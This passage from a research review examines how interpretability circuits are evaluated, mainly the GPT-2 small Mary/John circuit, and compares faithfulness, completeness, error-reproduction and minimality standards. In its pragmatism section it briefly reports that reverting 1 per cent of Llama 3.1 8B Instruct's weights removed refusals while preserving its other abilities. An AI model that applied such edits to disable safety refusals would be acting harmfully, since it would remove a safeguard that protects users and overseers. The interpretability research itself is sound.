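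In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared Matryoshka Attribution with their own method on the benchmark's public test data, using circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and task, CMD was about 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution and 0.24 for their method. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR came from overshoot.

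They also propose scoring the effects of removing a circuit. "Kill" is the damage to the target task, as a share of the damage from ablating every candidate component. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. Over fifteen combinations, on a version of net that gives small circuits more weight, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.36 and their own method averaged 0.48 with one setting per model. Matryoshka Attribution's worst score was slightly negative, so removing its top heads in that case harmed other tasks at least as much as the target task. A circuit that performs a task well by itself can therefore still be a poor target for disabling only that task.

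### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

GPT-2 small occasionally assigns a higher probability to "John" where "Mary" is correct. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, require a circuit to make the same mistakes as the full model. They tested the 26-head circuit by ablating the rest in three different ways.

| Ablation outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong |
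|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

With mean ablation, the circuit gives the right name on about 85 per cent of the sentences that the model gets wrong. This mismatch barely affects ordinary faithfulness scores because the model's errors are rare. The setting with the lowest faithfulness reproduces the most of these errors.

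Models tend to make errors when the top answers have nearly equal scores, and a small discrepancy can then flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared errors with correct answers chosen by equally small margins. On this task, a gap between the two remained for every circuit they tested.

If the circuit outputs "Mary" where the model outputs "John", the circuit is missing something that influences the model's output. Someone defending the circuit could fairly limit the claim to explaining how GPT-2 succeeds, but the missing influence is presumably also present on the sentences the model gets right.

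Zhang and colleagues recovered missing influences by restoring 63 combinations of a head and a token position that the circuit had omitted. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points. Random additions of matched size did less well, as did biasing the output towards the repeated name. The improved circuit is considerably larger, so reproducing more errors made it less minimal.

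### Every set that contains the important parts

The usual test of whether a circuit is sufficient on its own ablates everything outside it at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which every set of components that includes the important ones must be enough to produce the network's output.

If one component outside a circuit adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, ablating both changes nothing, so the circuit passes the usual test. Ablating only one moves the logit difference by 2, so the circuit fails the stricter test, and both components have to count as important.

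Checking every set is impossible in practice, because the 118 attention heads outside GPT-2 small's circuit for Mary and John form about 3 × 10³⁵ sets. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use gradients to search for the most damaging combination of ablations, including partial ones. They build the requirement into a method that splits a network's weights, rather than its heads, into simple pieces. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token.

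The pieces only partly met the requirement. After a 20-step search for a damaging combination, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 (zero means identical predictions), and the model's text was not entirely nonsensical. After 160 steps the divergence was 25.3, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" to that much searching. They doubt that complete robustness would be desirable, which leaves open how much is enough.

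The every-subset requirement does not replace completeness. A circuit with only one of two interchangeable heads is incomplete but still meets the requirement, because adding the other head does no harm.

### Does a better score mean a better account of the mechanism?

These standards would be easier to judge if researchers knew the true circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. The closest substitute is InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to implement known programs with weights similar to those of ordinary models.

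In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of model to test the faithfulness score. They replaced some parts of a published or known circuit with parts from outside it, keeping its size fixed. They then compared pairs of circuits on faithfulness, measured by how closely the output probabilities matched the model's on one set of prompts, and on how often each circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. Both measures used resampling outside the circuit. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agrees with the model less often on the new prompts.

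| Pairs compared | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John: published circuit and an edited one | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Mary and John: two edited circuits | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| InterpBench task 93: known circuit and an edited one | 1.1% | 0.0% | 71.7% |

The last row is the most informative, because the true circuit is known. The true circuit gave the model's answer 99.89 per cent of the time. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the better score was 61 percentage points worse on average, so it must have been the edited one. Optimising the zero-ablation score would therefore lead a researcher away from the true mechanism. With resampling or mean ablation, the same score almost never misranked a pair.

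The problem also affects circuits found by automatic search. On four tasks in ordinary trained transformers, faithfulness under resampling misranked 13 to 24 per cent of circuit pairs, depending on the search method, so improving the search does not help when the score ranks the better circuit lower.

Geng and colleagues attribute the persistent misrankings to the way ablation changes the signals outside a circuit. They chose 100 of these misrankings and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, which reversed 96 of them. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of signals was enough. The search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, so it had many chances to overturn a small difference, although each success also had to hold on new prompts.

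The result is harder to interpret for real models, because the measure that Geng and colleagues treat as the better guide is also based on behaviour under ablation. A misranking is therefore a disagreement between two imperfect measures. Their measure also barely tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors. GPT-2 small would be expected to make about one mistake in 100 test sentences about Mary and John, so the published circuit could score 99 per cent, as it did, without reproducing any of the model's mistakes.

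### Proof of mechanism or practical use?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to match each claim to the evidence for it. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The first rung covers associations, such as whether certain activations accompany a refusal to answer. The second covers interventions, such as whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular prompt would have led to a refusal if the activations had been different.

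Joshi and colleagues place circuit discovery on the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder, intervention. Ablating a circuit shows how that ablation affects the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but does not yet identify the circuit as the place where the behaviour happens. Patching therefore cannot establish necessity in general, because a different replacement value or set of prompts may give a different result.

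Counterfactuals, the third rung, are easier to test in a network than in a patient or an animal, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened. Counterfactuals about meaning, such as what the model would have done had it represented a request as harmless, are harder to test because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

Pragmatists, as Joshi and colleagues describe them, would judge interpretability by measurable success at some task instead of by whether it explains the model. Their best argument is that anyone can check whether an edit had the intended effect, whereas nobody can compare a circuit in GPT-2 with the true one, and even the strict standards rely on proxies that may disagree. Bushnaq and colleagues used their pieces to rewrite by hand the part of a small model that predicts emotions. Arora and colleagues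 found that returning 1 per cent of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction training stopped it refusing requests but preserved its other abilities.

A pragmatic test of an interpretation should still check what the interpretation contributed. In the refusal experiment, methods that could change every weight did about as well as the localised edit. Localising the change made the edit smaller but was not needed to achieve the effect.

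Those who want stricter proof argue that success on a test set doesn't show where a result will stop holding. Joshi and colleagues cite directions that predict a behaviour accurately but fail to control it, and circuits that are brittle when the prompts change. Someone needs to know the mechanism, not just that an edit worked last time, to have a reason to expect it to work in a new setting.

The two sides are closer than they appear when the practical goal is ambitious. Someone who only wants to stop one model from refusing needs to test for side effects, but may never need the mechanism. However, a circuit that gets the answer right in 85 per cent of the cases where the model gets it wrong can't be used to predict when the model will fail, so for that goal it doesn't meet even the pragmatist's standard.

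### The circuit for Mary and John against each standard

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, an online grading scheme, places the circuit's original evaluation on the second of five tiers, "causally suggestive", along with most published circuits. The separate results are more informative than a single grade. "Untested" means that no study discussed here reports a result for the 26 heads.

| Standard | What it demands | Result |
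|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone reproduces the average preference for the right name | 87% in the original test; depends on the method |
| Completeness | The circuit and the network respond alike to damage | Partly met: a gap of 0.30 in logit difference after removing the name movers |
| Causal scrubbing | Inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent are interchangeable | Untested |
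| Equivalence (Shi and colleagues) | The circuit and the network outscore each other about equally often | Failed |
| Independence (Shi and colleagues) | Nothing relevant to the task remains outside the circuit | Failed |
| Minimality (Shi and colleagues) | No connection is superfluous | Failed: about 20% are removable |
| Validation axioms (Palumbo and colleagues) | Every step of a written program matches the network | Untested |
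| *MIB* | High faithfulness across circuit sizes | Not applicable: it ranks search methods |
| Net damage (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | Removal harms this task more than others | Untested |
| Error reproduction (Zhang and colleagues) | The circuit makes the model's mistakes | 15.2% of errors with mean ablation |
| Every subset (Bushnaq and colleagues) | The circuit works with any part of the rest present | Untested |
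| Role and organisation (Hu and colleagues) | Each part's operation and their dependencies are known | Good evidence for the name movers, thinner for other heads |
| Practical use | The circuit supports useful predictions or edits | Poor at predicting errors; edits untested |
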